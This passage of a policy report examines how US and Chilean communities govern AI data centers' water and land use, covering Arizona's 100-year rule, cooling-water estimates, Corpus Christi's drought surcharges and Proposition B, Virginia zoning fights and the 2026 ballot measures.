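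The state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, makes the decision. She can consider how much water is available, how much the old and new uses consume, whether the project is feasible and whether it would harm the public welfare. She can't decide based on the number of protests alone. Some people copied their protests from activist apps and left the instructions in. She expects to hold a hearing, and a decision can take up to 18 months. Whoever loses can then go to court.

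Residents elsewhere say they didn't get that chance. In November, an environmental group sued New Mexico's state engineer for approving the use of hundreds of millions of gallons of water to build the Project Jupiter data center. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) alleges that the state let irrigation water go to the site without the public notice and hearing that the law requires. The court has not yet ruled on the plaintiff's claim.

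*The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes a developer that is suing and wants to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland after a utility district refused to supply its cooling water. If the developer wins, a utility's refusal could do less to protect other water users wherever there is farmland to buy.

### Arizona's 100-year rule for homes

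Arizona asks more of homebuilders than of data centers. The state has active management areas, including those around Phoenix and Tucson, where it restricts groundwater pumping. A new subdivision there can't go ahead without an "assured water supply". A summary from the Arizona House of Representatives sets out what this means:

- enough good-quality water, legally and physically available without interruption for at least 100 years
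- groundwater use that fits the area's management plan and goal
- enough money to build the necessary pipes and other equipment

A builder can prove this for one subdivision and get a certificate, or connect the homes to a utility that has already proved it for its whole service area.

A data center isn't a subdivision, so it doesn't need such a certificate, but it does need a right or permit to pump groundwater. Compute Law Blog, an unofficial guide, cites an industrial permit under section 45-515 of Arizona's statutes that lets a data center outside a city's service area pump its own groundwater.

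Data centers and homebuilders can face very different requirements even for a modest amount of water. Tucson's Project Blue data center has permits for 96 acre-feet a year, about as much as 285 homes would use. A builder of that many homes would have to show where 9,600 acre-feet would come from over the next century.

Protecting home buyers makes sense because a family that puts its savings into a house can lose nearly everything if the well fails, while a technology company can hire its own hydrologists and write off a bad site. But the homes and the data center may share an aquifer. If the data center pumps it down, the family could lose its water even with a certificate.

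Factories don't need a certificate either, and some rental developments avoid the rule because the builder never divides the land into lots for sale. The rule therefore doesn't simply separate homes from AI data centers.

The difference became more important in 2023, when the state stopped issuing new certificates that relied on groundwater around Phoenix. Since then, a 2025 law has let homebuilders in parts of the state use groundwater credits from farmland that goes out of irrigation. In March 2026, Arizona Water Company received a 100-year designation that officials say could support more than 80,000 homes in Pinal County, according to Western Water's *Arizona marks major water policy milestone* (2026). A utility with a designation has to count all its customers' demand against its 100-year supply, so serving a data center leaves less water for homes.

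Attempts to regulate data centers directly have failed so far. Two 2026 bills, HB 2467 and HB 2820, would have capped the water they use for cooling. Critics said rigid limits ignored Arizona's extreme seasonal heat, and the bills died, according to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers Topical Report* (2026). *A golden goose and a gold rush* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Kris Mayes called for a statewide moratorium on data centers at the end of August, largely because a new Colorado River deal will cut Arizona's supply.

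### How much water 100 megawatts needs

Servers that draw 100 MW around the clock use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. At a common rule of thumb of 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, they would use 4.3 million liters (1.14 million gallons) of water a day, enough for about 3,800 US homes using 300 gallons each.

The rule of thumb is higher than today's industry averages. Han and colleagues calculate 2024 averages of 0.55 liters for the largest technology companies they studied and 0.65 for companies that rent out data center space. At those rates, the same 100 MW would use as much water as about 1,200 to 1,400 homes. Individual sites vary widely, however, from some that use almost no water to some that use more than twice the average.

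The gap is much wider for consumptive use. If a home consumes 10% of its 300 gallons, the 1.14 million gallons that the data center evaporates equals the consumption of about 38,000 homes. The figure of 3,800 homes is the fairer comparison if the town is short of pipe capacity, and 38,000 is fairer if it is short of river water.

A utility has to size its treatment plant for demand on the hottest day, which neither figure shows. The table compares two kinds of 100 MW site, using peaking factors in the range Han and colleagues found. It assumes that a home's use doubles to 600 gallons that day.

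| Kind of cooling | Average day | Hottest day | Homes, by average use | Homes, by hottest-day use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers that evaporate water all year | 1.14 million gallons | 2.5 million gallons | 3,800 | 4,200 |
| Air cooling, with evaporation in hot weather only | 100,000 gallons | 1 million gallons | 330 | 1,700 |

The average is a fair guide to the first site but badly misleading for the second. A developer could truthfully tell the town council that the second site would use no more water on average than 330 homes, but the utility would have to reserve enough capacity for 1,700.

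This has already caused trouble in Iowa. One large data center there uses relatively little water in the cooler months, but its summer demand made it the local utility's biggest customer for the whole of 2024 and 2025. West Des Moines Water Works had announced in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they used technology that significantly reduced their peak water use.

Storage tanks can help for a few hours, but not through a month of extreme heat. A better first step would be to make developers disclose their peak water use. AB 2619, a bill before California's legislature in mid-2026, would require them to tell their water supplier, under penalty of perjury, how much water they expect to use on the highest day, in the highest month and in an average year.

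### Saving water by using more power

Evaporation is an efficient way to get rid of heat. Each liter of water that evaporates carries away nearly 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour of heat.

A dry cooler blows outside air over coils of warm liquid instead of evaporating water. On a cool day this takes little power. On an Arizona afternoon, the outside air may be too hot to cool the liquid enough, so the data center has to run compressors, as an air conditioner does, which takes more power.

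If water cooling cuts a data center's power draw by 25 to 35% on a hot afternoon, a site that draws 100 MW with it would draw 133 to 154 MW with air cooling. The additional 33 to 54 MW could supply about 13,000 to 21,500 homes drawing 2.5 kW each. The difference is smaller over a whole year. Han and colleagues compared two data centers in Nevada owned by the same company, and the one that mostly avoided evaporative cooling used 6 to 10% more electricity for the same amount of computing.

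Some of the water saved by air cooling is lost elsewhere, because air cooling uses more electricity and many power plants use water for cooling. Anderson and Stellato cite an estimate that generating electricity for US data centers consumed about 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, over 12 times what the data centers used directly. Power plants seldom use drinking water, though, so a town with a small treatment plant may still be better off with air cooling. A region already close to blackouts on hot evenings may prefer evaporative cooling if it has water to spare.

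The "closed-loop" cooling that companies often advertise can still require a lot of water. The loop carries heat away from the servers, but the data center still has to release that heat outdoors. One Indiana site with a closed loop reserved 8 million gallons a day for evaporation during the hottest weather, nearly a third of the new supply for the surrounding district. The data center may not be able to run at full capacity until that water arrives in 2031. A council that wants to know how much water a project will take from its system should ask how the project cools the liquid in the loop.

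### The Dalles: one customer uses nearly 40%

Twenty years ago, Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, Oregon, a town of about 16,000 people. In 2021 it agreed with the city to pay for water system improvements and transfer groundwater rights from a former aluminum smelter site to the city. Google would then buy its water as a city customer.

The city at first went to court to keep Google's water use secret. Records released after the case ended showed that the company's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. By 2025 they were using around 550 million gallons, or nearly 40% of the city's consumptive use, according to Anderson and Stellato. That is about as much as 5,000 homes use.

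The city can't easily expand its water supply. Han and colleagues note that its reservoir is on federal land, so an expansion needs a federal environmental review and approval. The city has considered asking for a law that would transfer the land to it. In November, Google marked its anniversary with new community grants and noted that it has invested $7 billion in Oregon (Bowman, 2026, in *Building the right way*).

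The deal gave the city money and water rights it would not otherwise have had. It also made the city's finances and water planning depend heavily on one company. Residents did not learn how much water the company used until after a fight over public records.

### Tucson: the city refuses and the developer drills

Project Blue was originally supposed to use Tucson's drinking water while the developer built a pipeline, then switch to the city's recycled water. The site was outside the city, so Tucson would have had to annex it. In August 2025, after months of protests, the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

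The developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to air cooling and kept the 290-acre site. It has since cleared the land and drilled wells, and says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). A company called Bobcat Tucson Water owns the wells and holds the permits for 96 acre-feet (31 million gallons) a year.

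That is a success for the protesters, at least on water. A 100 MW site using 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour would need more than 13 times as much. But the vote also took away the city's main source of influence over the project. Tucson now requires large customers to submit a water conservation plan before they get service. This requirement doesn't apply to a data center with its own wells, because it isn't a customer.

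Public pressure continued to affect the project's water supply in smaller ways. Cree (2026) reports in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that a Tucson recycling business stopped providing water to the construction crews in July after a backlash.

### Cerrillos: a court ruling and a new rule

In 2020 Chile approved a Google data center in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago. Google held rights to three wells there and planned to pump up to 169 liters of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million liters a day. That is more than three times as much as in the 100 MW example.

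The municipality and 14 residents challenged the approval. After Google offered to use air cooling, the municipality and 13 of the residents withdrew, leaving one resident to continue the case, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*. On February 26, 2024, the environmental court, Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), partly annulled the approval because the environmental review had not properly assessed the aquifer. Google could not build until a new review considered how climate change would affect the water supply.

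The court ruled for the residents because it found that the government had approved the project without knowing enough about the aquifer. It didn't rank drinking water against data centers, although the ruling is sometimes described as a victory for drinking water. Chilean law does favor households more strongly than Colorado's, because a 2022 reform of Chile's Water Code gives human consumption priority both when the state grants water rights and when it limits their use.

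Google dropped the original design in September 2024 and returned in mid-2026 with a $200 million air-cooled version. By then the government had changed the rules on which projects need a review. *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026) explains that projects storing more than 80 tons of diesel used to need one, but the limit rose to 1,000 tons in January 2026. The new data center would store almost 700 tons for its 44 backup generators. In October, Chile's environmental agency decided the project could go ahead without a review, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Parra, 2026).

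Civil society groups had already asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August to demand an explanation from Chile. They argue that the government changed precisely the limits that used to bring data centers under review. The aquifer is much safer than under the 2020 plan because the new cooling system doesn't use water. But the site will have a 120 MW electrical substation, and builders are putting up homes closer and closer to it. Without a review, nearby residents have no formal way to make Google answer their questions about noise, heat and diesel fumes.

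## Deciding who uses less in a drought

A city with a right to a river can still run short of water in a dry year, and so can a data center with a contract with the city. When reservoirs run low, the local utility usually follows a drought contingency plan, a set of restrictions that become stricter as the supply falls.

Corpus Christi, Texas, nearly used the emergency part of its plan in 2026. The city supplies about 500,000 people in seven counties. According to *Corpus Christi plans to declare a ‘water emergency.’ What does that mean?* (Baddour, Satija and Salazar, 2026), industry uses more than half of the water. The large users are mostly refineries and chemical plants, not data centers. But a smaller town can depend just as heavily on one data center company, as The Dalles does on Google.

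### From lawn watering to emergency cuts

The first stages of the City of Corpus Christi's *Drought Contingency Plan* (2025) depend on how full the city's two main reservoirs are, taken together. The table includes the household limit that the city council added in 2026.

| Stage | When it starts | Target cut | Households | Large industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Below 50% full | 5% | Voluntary limits on watering | Voluntary limits on watering |
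| Stage 1 | Below 40% | 5% | Sprinklers once a week | City urges companies to use less |
| Stage 2 | Below 30% | 10% | Sprinklers every other week | Same, with a possible surcharge |
| Stage 3 | Below 20% | 15% | No watering of grass or filling of pools | Same, with a higher possible surcharge |
| Level 1 emergency | 180 days before demand exceeds supply | 25% | 6,000 gallons a month | 25% below past use |
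| Level 2 emergency | Supply or pressure is about to fail | 50% | Whatever cuts are necessary | Whatever cuts are necessary |

Corpus Christi's city manager can start or end a stage of water restrictions early. *The City of Corpus Christi moving to Stage 1 water restrictions* (Flores-Herrera, August 2026) described the Stage 1 limits as voluntary, but the city's plan makes them mandatory. Violators can be fined up to $500 a day, and the city can shut off their water after a second violation.

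The limits on lawns, pools and fountains apply to companies too, but a refinery uses most of its water for cooling and processing. The plan does not limit that use until a Level 1 emergency.

This makes the targets hard to meet. Suppose industry uses 55% of the water and doesn't cut back. To reduce total demand by 15%, everyone else would have to use a third less. Some homes can do that by letting the lawn die, but an apartment with no lawn can't.

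In either emergency, the council can also stop approving new or larger water connections. That protects existing customers from a new data center, but it also stops new homes.

### Different ways to divide a shortage

Suppose a town's homes use 6 million gallons of water a day, 4 million of it indoors, and one large plant uses 4 million. A drought cuts the supply from 10 million gallons a day to 7.5 million.

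| Rule | Homes get | The plant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts by 25% | 4.5 million gallons | 3.0 million |
| Indoor use comes first, and users share the rest | 5.2 million | 2.3 million |
| Industry cuts first | 6.0 million | 1.5 million |
| The plant has a contract for 4 million | 3.5 million | 4.0 million |

Equal cuts are simple and look fair, and Texas law favors them. Section 11.039 of the Water Code generally requires suppliers to divide scarce water in proportion to each customer's entitlement. A Texas city that made industry cut its use first could therefore face a lawsuit.

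Protecting indoor use makes more sense for health, because drinking and flushing matter more than watering a lawn. A town still has to decide how much indoor use is essential, and a flat amount per home is harder on a family of seven than on a couple.

Cutting industry's water first protects homes best, but residents can lose their jobs as a result. A large plant may be unable to run at all on 1.5 million gallons a day. A data center might be able to move some computing to another region, but it couldn't replace water as easily as it can replace grid power with a backup generator.

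The contract is the worst of these rules for households because it leaves them half a million gallons a day short of what they use indoors. A town that promises a data center a fixed volume of water should make that promise subject to its drought plan.

A surcharge, or extra charge for water during a drought, doesn't guarantee any particular cut in use. If homes in the town responded by using 20% less and the plant paid the surcharge without cutting its use, total use would still be 8.8 million gallons a day, 1.3 million more than the supply.

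The San Antonio Water System (SAWS) applies its surcharge only to high use. Under SAWS's *Drought Surcharge*, a home pays an extra $10.37 per 1,000 gallons above 20,000 gallons a month in Stage 3, or above 12,000 in Stage 4. Most families can cook, wash and flush without reaching either threshold. A family that uses 25,000 gallons in Stage 3 pays about $52 more that month.

### How an equal percentage rewards high use

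The effect of an equal percentage cut depends on the baseline, the amount of water use the utility cuts from. Suppose two data centers do the same work and each needs 30 million gallons a month. One has used that much for years, while the other has used 40 million because it never fixed its leaks or reused its cooling water.

A 25% cut for both data centers penalizes the company that saved water before anyone required it to. The careful data center gets 22.5 million gallons and has to reduce its computing or find other water. The wasteful one gets 30 million, which is all it needs once it stops wasting water.

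A baseline taken from a contract can be even more generous. If a third data center uses 30 million gallons a month but has reserved 60 million for future growth, a 25% cut leaves it with 45 million. It could use 50% more water during the drought while its neighbors cut back.

The same problem can arise between households. *Apartment residents could get less water than homeowners* (Bishop, June 2026) reported that Corpus Christi's emergency plan could give apartment residents far less water than people in houses. Every house gets the same baseline, but an apartment building's baseline depends on its past use. If a building has used 3,500 gallons per apartment, a 25% cut leaves each apartment 2,625 gallons, while a house gets 6,000.

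### What Corpus Christi planned for an emergency

In April 2026 the city expected to declare a Level 1 emergency by September. The two reservoirs fell below 8% in May, and the city had to decide what a 25% cut would mean for each customer.

The first proposal gave every house a baseline of 7,000 gallons a month, which left 5,250 after the cut. A household that used more could be fined $500 and eventually lose its water. Council members objected. In May they raised the baseline to 8,000 gallons and dropped the penalties for going over the limit, as Webb (2026) reported in *Parched Corpus Christi threatens to cut off water to refineries*. Residents can still be fined for watering their lawns.

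The final rules are in the City of Corpus Christi's *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency Policies* (2026). A large user's baseline is its own average use from 2022 through 2024, calculated separately for summer, winter and the months between. The averages leave out the lowest values, which raises the baseline slightly. All customers pay $4 per 1,000 gallons for use above their reduced allocation and $8 for use above their full baseline.

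The city called an earlier version of these rules "residential-first" in *City Council Approves Updates to Level 1 Water Emergency Policies*. That label is mostly fair for people in houses. About 70% of homes already used less than the original 5,250-gallon limit, so they would not have to cut back under the 6,000-gallon limit. In April the city wanted to save 15.7 million gallons a day and expected none of the savings to come from households.

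Households had little water left to save. Webb reports that four of the largest plants used an average of 818.6 million gallons a month from 2022 through 2024, while all residential customers together used 374 million in April 2026. A 25% cut at the four plants would save about 205 million gallons a month. Households would have had to cut their April use by 55% to save as much, and they were already barred from watering their lawns that month.

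But the plants might not have saved that much either. City Manager Peter Zanoni said the three-year averages would still give large users more water than they were using, according to KRIS 6 News' *City reverses course on residential water baseline*. The rule would have saved nothing at those plants if that was true even after the 25% cut, and less than 25% of their current use if it was true only before the cut.

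Enforcement was also uncertain. According to KRIS 6 News' *Draft presentation obtained by KRIS 6 projects Corpus Christi water emergency*, surcharges might be the only way to enforce the cuts on businesses in a Level 1 emergency. Nick Winkelmann, the water utility's chief operating officer, later told the council that the city could shut off a plant's water as a last resort, though he expected every large user to meet its limit.

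A surcharge may not be enough to make a large industrial user comply. Baddour and colleagues report that one Exxon plastics plant uses 13 million gallons of water a day, or 390 million in a 30-day month. If that were its baseline and it ignored the 25% cut, it would owe $390,000 a month in surcharges. Exxon might well find that cheaper than producing less plastic.

The city never had to use these rules. Rain and new groundwater wells improved the supply, and in June the city moved the expected Level 1 emergency to September 2027 (City of Corpus Christi, *Corpus Christi Water Provides Update on Level 1 Water Emergency Projections*). On August 4 it ended Stage 3 restrictions after 596 days (Rackley, 2026, *Corpus Christi ends 18-month Stage 3 water restrictions*). The reservoirs were 40.2% full at the end of November, with Stage 1 still in force (Benitez, 2026, *Local water supply hits 40.2%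 capacity*). All restrictions can end once the reservoirs have stayed above 50% for 15 days.

### The exemption industry bought

Since October 2018, industrial customers in Corpus Christi that use at least 100,000 gallons a day have been able to buy an exemption from drought surcharges. They pay an extra $0.31 per 1,000 gallons all the time, and the city saves the money for a water supply that doesn't depend on rain. About 10 customers bought the exemption.

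The exemption fee for the Exxon plant is about $121,000 a month. At the rates in the 2025 plan, a Stage 2 surcharge would cost the plant about $1.1 million a month, and a Stage 3 surcharge would cost twice that. The reservoirs were below 30% for 29 months, and below 20% for most of that time. If the council had charged those rates throughout, the plant would have owed more than $50 million without the exemption and about $3.5 million with it.

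But the council never charged anyone a drought surcharge. Joe McComb, who was mayor when the program began, told Inside Climate News that the companies had therefore received no special treatment (*Corpus Christi Seeks to Block Referendum on Industrial Water Charge*). The companies' spokesman, Bob Paulison, compared the fee to insurance. Critics replied that the fee removed the largest users' incentive to save water.

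The critics have the stronger argument about conservation. The city gave up its main way of raising the price for the customers who used most of its water when it sold the exemption. The exemption probably also made it harder to charge households, who would have asked why refineries didn't have to pay. The fee raised only about $6 million a year, while debt payments on the planned seawater desalination plant would be an estimated $68 million a year.

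The fee's other benefits are less clear. The City of Corpus Christi's *City Statement* says companies that pay it must still follow all restrictions and cuts. But the city code exempts them from city-ordered cuts during Stages 1, 2 and 3, except where state law requires cuts. The exemption may have made little difference, because the plan doesn't limit industrial processes in those stages. The city long held that the exemption also spared companies surcharges in a Level 1 emergency, but changed its position in May.

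Households may have been helping to pay for large users' water in ordinary years too. Corpus Christi officials said residents and small businesses had subsidized industrial water bills for years, according to KWBU's *Corpus Christi gave $100M in water discounts to industry giants* (2026). Industrial customers are challenging the city's current rates before the state's utility commission and want an $80 million refund.

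### Proposition B

On November 3, 2026, Corpus Christi voters approved Proposition B, which ends the exemption. Large users will pay at least $3 per 1,000 gallons in Stage 2, $6 in Stage 3 and $12 in an emergency. The charge will apply to all water use above 12,842,000 gallons a month, even if a plant has made its required cuts, which gives plants a reason to save more than the minimum.

The change won't take effect for at least five years (Baddour, Salazar and Cihak, 2026, *Corpus Christi Approves Water Charges for Industrial Giants*). The city's agreements with the companies require five years' notice, which the city has now given (Clow, 2026, *Corpus Christi puts large water users on notice after Prop B passes*). If another severe drought comes in 2028, the companies can still use the exemption they bought in 2018.

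Lawsuits could weaken the measure before then. It covers industrial plants that buy their water from other towns and water districts, but Zanoni said the city can't set those suppliers' rates, according to The Texas Tribune's *Corpus Christi ballot to include water fee hike for industry* (2026). Proposition B also doesn't require the city to break existing contracts. When the program ends, the code requires the city to return to the companies any money in the exemption fund that it hasn't spent or committed.

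An ordinance by the City of Corpus Christi (2026) defines large industrial users to include "large-scale data-center operations" that use at least 100,000 gallons a day, averaged over any monthly billing period. A data center that size will therefore have to follow the same drought rules as a refinery, and it can't buy a new exemption.

The surcharge itself would hardly affect a data center. The 100 MW site in the previous section, which evaporates 1.14 million gallons a day, would pay about $64,000 a month in Stage 2 and $256,000 in an emergency. At the $1,000 of revenue per megawatt-hour assumed earlier, the site would take in about $72 million a month, so even the emergency surcharge would be less than 0.4% of its revenue.

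A data center that evaporates water only in hot weather might pay no surcharge. If it used 1 million gallons a day for 10 days and none for the rest of the month, its monthly total would stay below the threshold. For such a site, a daily limit would protect households better than a monthly charge.

The required cuts are also hard to calculate for a data center that opens in 2027, because it will have no water use from 2022 through 2024 to average. If the city used the data center's contract volume instead, the company could get an oversized baseline like the one described above.

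### State laws on reporting and recycled water

A utility needs to know how much water a data center uses, and when, to set a fair baseline or a daily limit. States have been slow to require this information. In 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 93, a bill on reporting data centers' water use, and legislators later tried again with AB 2619. Few companies answered the Texas survey in April 2026.

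A 2025 Minnesota law requires an early state review of data centers that plan to use more than 100 million gallons of water a year. The 100 MW site that evaporates water all year would use about 416 million gallons and need the review. The site that evaporates water only in hot weather would use about 37 million gallons and avoid the review, even though it might need 1 million gallons on the hottest day. A threshold based on peak daily use would cover both.

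California's Water Code has long treated the use of drinking water in cooling towers as wasteful if suitable recycled water is available at a reasonable cost. Proposition B encourages recycling by exempting recycled water from the surcharge. But the supply of wastewater also shrinks in a drought, because households that take shorter showers send less water to the treatment plant.

### Farms and golf courses

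Data center companies often reply that farms and golf courses use much more water than they do, and this is often true. If a desert golf course uses 450 acre-feet a year, Project Blue's permits near Tucson allow about a fifth of that, or 96 acre-feet. A 100 MW data center cooled by evaporating water all year would use nearly 1,300 acre-feet, about as much as three such courses. But about 210 acres of alfalfa would use the same amount, at 6 acre-feet per acre, and many farms are larger than that.

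The comparison is useful for a state deciding how to divide a river, but much less useful for a town whose treatment plant is at capacity, because a farm that irrigates from a canal doesn't use the plant. If the farm stopped growing alfalfa, the town would still need pipes, treatment capacity and a legal right to the water before households could use it.

Golf courses that use city water are a better comparison, but they have to cut back much earlier in a drought than data centers do. Corpus Christi lets them water only on set days in Stage 1, bans city drinking water on fairways in Stage 2 and bans all watering of grass in Stage 3. A course that uses 400,000 gallons a day in a normal summer might use almost none in Stage 3. None of these stages requires a data center to use less water for cooling, and it would probably need more in a hot, dry summer.

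## Deciding where data centers may be built

A city council or county board usually decides whether a data center can be built, because local governments control zoning. Residents have more influence over this decision than over the grid or water rights. They can speak at a hearing, vote out council or board members and, in many places, put the question on the ballot themselves.

### How a proposal gets approved

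| Route | Who decides | Public hearing | What approval does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By right | Planning staff | No | Confirms that the drawings follow the code |
| Special exception, also called a conditional or special use permit | Usually the elected board | Yes | Allows one project, often with conditions |
| Rezoning | The elected board | Yes | Changes what owners may build on the land |

If a county's zoning code allows data centers by right in an office park, and a company's plans to build one there meet the code's rules on things like height and drainage, the county has to approve them even if the neighbors object.

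If the code requires a special exception, the planning commission, which advises the elected board, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The board then holds its own hearing and votes. It can refuse the project or attach conditions.

If the land is a farm, the company will probably need to have it rezoned. The board may first have to amend the comprehensive plan, the county's long-range map of what should go where. In Virginia, developers who want a rezoning usually offer proffers, which are voluntary promises about the project that become binding if the board accepts them. Still, a developer that offers too little risks losing the vote.

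A hearing is less useful when officials have promised to keep the details secret. UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability's *Introducing POWERLESS* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities signed confidentiality agreements with data center companies.

After the vote, the losing side can sue. Virginia judges give a board a lot of freedom to decide whether a project is a good idea but require it to follow the set procedure, according to Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026). Neighbors who sue must live or own property close to the site and show a particular harm, such as noise, damage to a well or a lower property value. They have 30 days to sue over faulty public notice.

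### What a board can and can't require

In 2023, the Prince William County board approved the Digital Gateway, a plan for as many as 37 data centers beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. The developers agreed in their proffers to limit noise at the edge of nearby residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night. The approvals also set height limits of 60 to 85 feet for most buildings.

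The noise limits didn't apply to construction or to emergency generators during a power outage, so a family without electricity could have heard dozens of generators keeping the data centers running.

A board can also require setbacks, which are minimum distances between the buildings and the property line. Noise from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a generator that measures 67 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 61 at 200 feet and 55 at 400. Noise from a long row of machines fades more slowly, so a large data center may need a much wider setback than a single generator would.

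Other common conditions limit generator testing to certain hours, or require air cooling or recycled water. A recycled water requirement works only if the local utility has recycled water to sell. State agencies generally issue the air pollution permits for generators.

A county board usually can't decide who gets power. It can't order Dominion Energy to reserve 20 MW for apartments, connect a school before a data center, or charge households less. In Virginia, the State Corporation Commission approves major transmission lines, and a county board can't veto them.

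Loudoun County's board of supervisors has some bargaining power when a utility needs its approval for a substation. According to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026), a Vantage data center in the county had been running on natural gas turbines around the clock because Dominion couldn't supply it until 2040. Neighbors had complained for months about high-pitched noise and fumes. On November 5, 2026, the board approved Dominion's Golden Substation after the utility agreed to connect Vantage in about two years so the company could remove the turbines.

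The agreement should help the people living beside the turbines. But it lets one data center connect about 12 years earlier, and unless Dominion has found extra capacity, someone else may have to wait longer. A county board has no good way to check that. Opponents had also urged the board to judge the substation separately from the promise about the turbines.

### Loudoun County: from automatic approval to a pause

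Loudoun County used to allow data centers by right in many places, including land zoned for offices and research parks near homes. D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* reports that by 2022 companies had started building on parcels they had bought years earlier. Opposition grew in 2023, when Dominion announced it needed four new overhead transmission lines.

On March 18, 2025, the board voted 7-2 to end by-right approval. Every new data center now needs a special exception, with hearings before both the planning commission and the board (Schneider and Stolley, 2025). The change exempted projects already in progress. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* counts 23 exempt data centers that had not yet been built.

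Two supervisors wanted those 23 projects to go through hearings too. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* reports that on September 1, 2026, the board put off a vote on setting an expiration date for the exemptions and asked the county attorney for a legal opinion.

The board had reason to be careful because Virginia protects vested rights. If a government has approved a specific project, and the owner has relied on that approval in good faith and spent substantial money on the project, a later zoning change generally can't stop it. McGuireWoods' *Court of Appeals Confirms Vested Rights Doctrine in Virginia* describes a 2025 ruling in which the court interpreted this protection broadly. A developer that has poured foundations has a much stronger claim than one that has only filed drawings, so the protection might cover some of the 23 projects and not others.

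In July the board had also asked its staff to study pausing new applications until the county finished rewriting its data center standards, which it expected to do in spring 2027. The new standards will also cover substations and backup power, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*. The board approved the pause on November 17. Yurrita (2026) reports in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* that the pause lasts 10 months, but Cornfield (2026) reports in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* that it lasts 12 and also delays approvals for substations.

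Developers had almost four months' warning between the July vote and the pause, enough time to file applications. The pause also won't reduce the power used by Loudoun's existing data centers, which number more than 250, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). The exempt projects could keep adding demand for years.

Some companies are giving up on contested sites, while others are going to court. In October, Amazon dropped its plans for data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, which residents and elected officials had been fighting (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). By December 4, two other companies had sued Loudoun County for denying applications for a data center and a substation (Key, 2026, *Two companies sue Loudoun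 County over denied data center and substation applications*).

### The Digital Gateway and a missing newspaper ad

The Digital Gateway's three rezonings covered 1,760 acres, mostly farmland, and would have allowed 22.2 million square feet of buildings. The planning commission and county staff recommended that the board reject them. At the December 2023 hearing, the public spoke for more than 17 hours. The board approved all three by a 4-3 vote, with one abstention, about 27 hours after the meeting began.

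The approval failed in court because of its newspaper advertising. As Judge Stuart Raphael (2026) explains in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, the county planned to run ads in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5, but the board's clerk didn't confirm the order by the deadline, and the first ad never ran.

The county then ran ads on December 2, 5 and 9 for a hearing on December 12. State law required at least six days between the first two ads, and the county's ordinance required at least five days between the second ad and the hearing. No two of the ads met both rules. The ads also told residents where to read the proposed ordinances, but these weren't available until December 7.

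One supervisor had moved to postpone the hearing until the county could give proper notice, but the board rejected his motion 5-3. A delay of a few weeks would have put the decision before a newly elected board, whose incoming chair opposed the project.

A trial judge struck down the rezonings in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals of Virginia unanimously upheld that decision on March 31, 2026. The county and one developer, Compass, stopped contesting the ruling in April. Potomac Local (2026) reports that the other developer, QTS, withdrew its appeal to the state's supreme court on July 2 and ended the project. The appeals court's ruling is therefore the last one in the case.

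The ruling protects residents less than it may seem to. The court didn't decide that 37 data centers were too many or that the land should stay rural. In an earlier case over the same project, it had rejected residents' claim that supervisors had a legal duty to listen to and consider their comments. A board that runs its ads on time can therefore hold a hearing, ignore what residents say and vote for the data centers. State lawmakers have since dropped the requirement for six days between ads, which makes that mistake easier to avoid.

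Politics has changed more than the law. On July 7, five days after QTS withdrew, the county board unanimously rejected another huge project, the Dulles South Innovation Center. Until September, data centers in a special zone of the county did not need a vote from the board. The board ended this by-right approval that month, according to Lewis in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

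### What voters decided on November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers almost everywhere. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and attributes the results partly to anger over utility bills and pollution. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures, probably because it used different criteria for which ones to include.

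*American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers* (Gault, 2026) reports that six cities banned data centers and 12 places limited how many megawatts they could draw. It also reports that Greg Abbott, who had promoted Texas as a center of AI before ordering the audit in August, lost his race for a fourth term as governor. His loss is weaker evidence of voters' views on data centers than the local measures are, because people choose a governor for many reasons.

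A limit on megawatts gives a town some control over demand, but it doesn't reserve the unused power for homes. A company might also get around a 20 MW cap on each data center by building five of them side by side. Montgomery County, Maryland, avoids this in its rules by counting a group of facilities together.

Whether a measure binds the local government depends on its legal form. An advisory question only shows officials what voters want. An ordinance or a city charter amendment has legal force, and voters can use a referendum to cancel a rezoning that the council has already approved.

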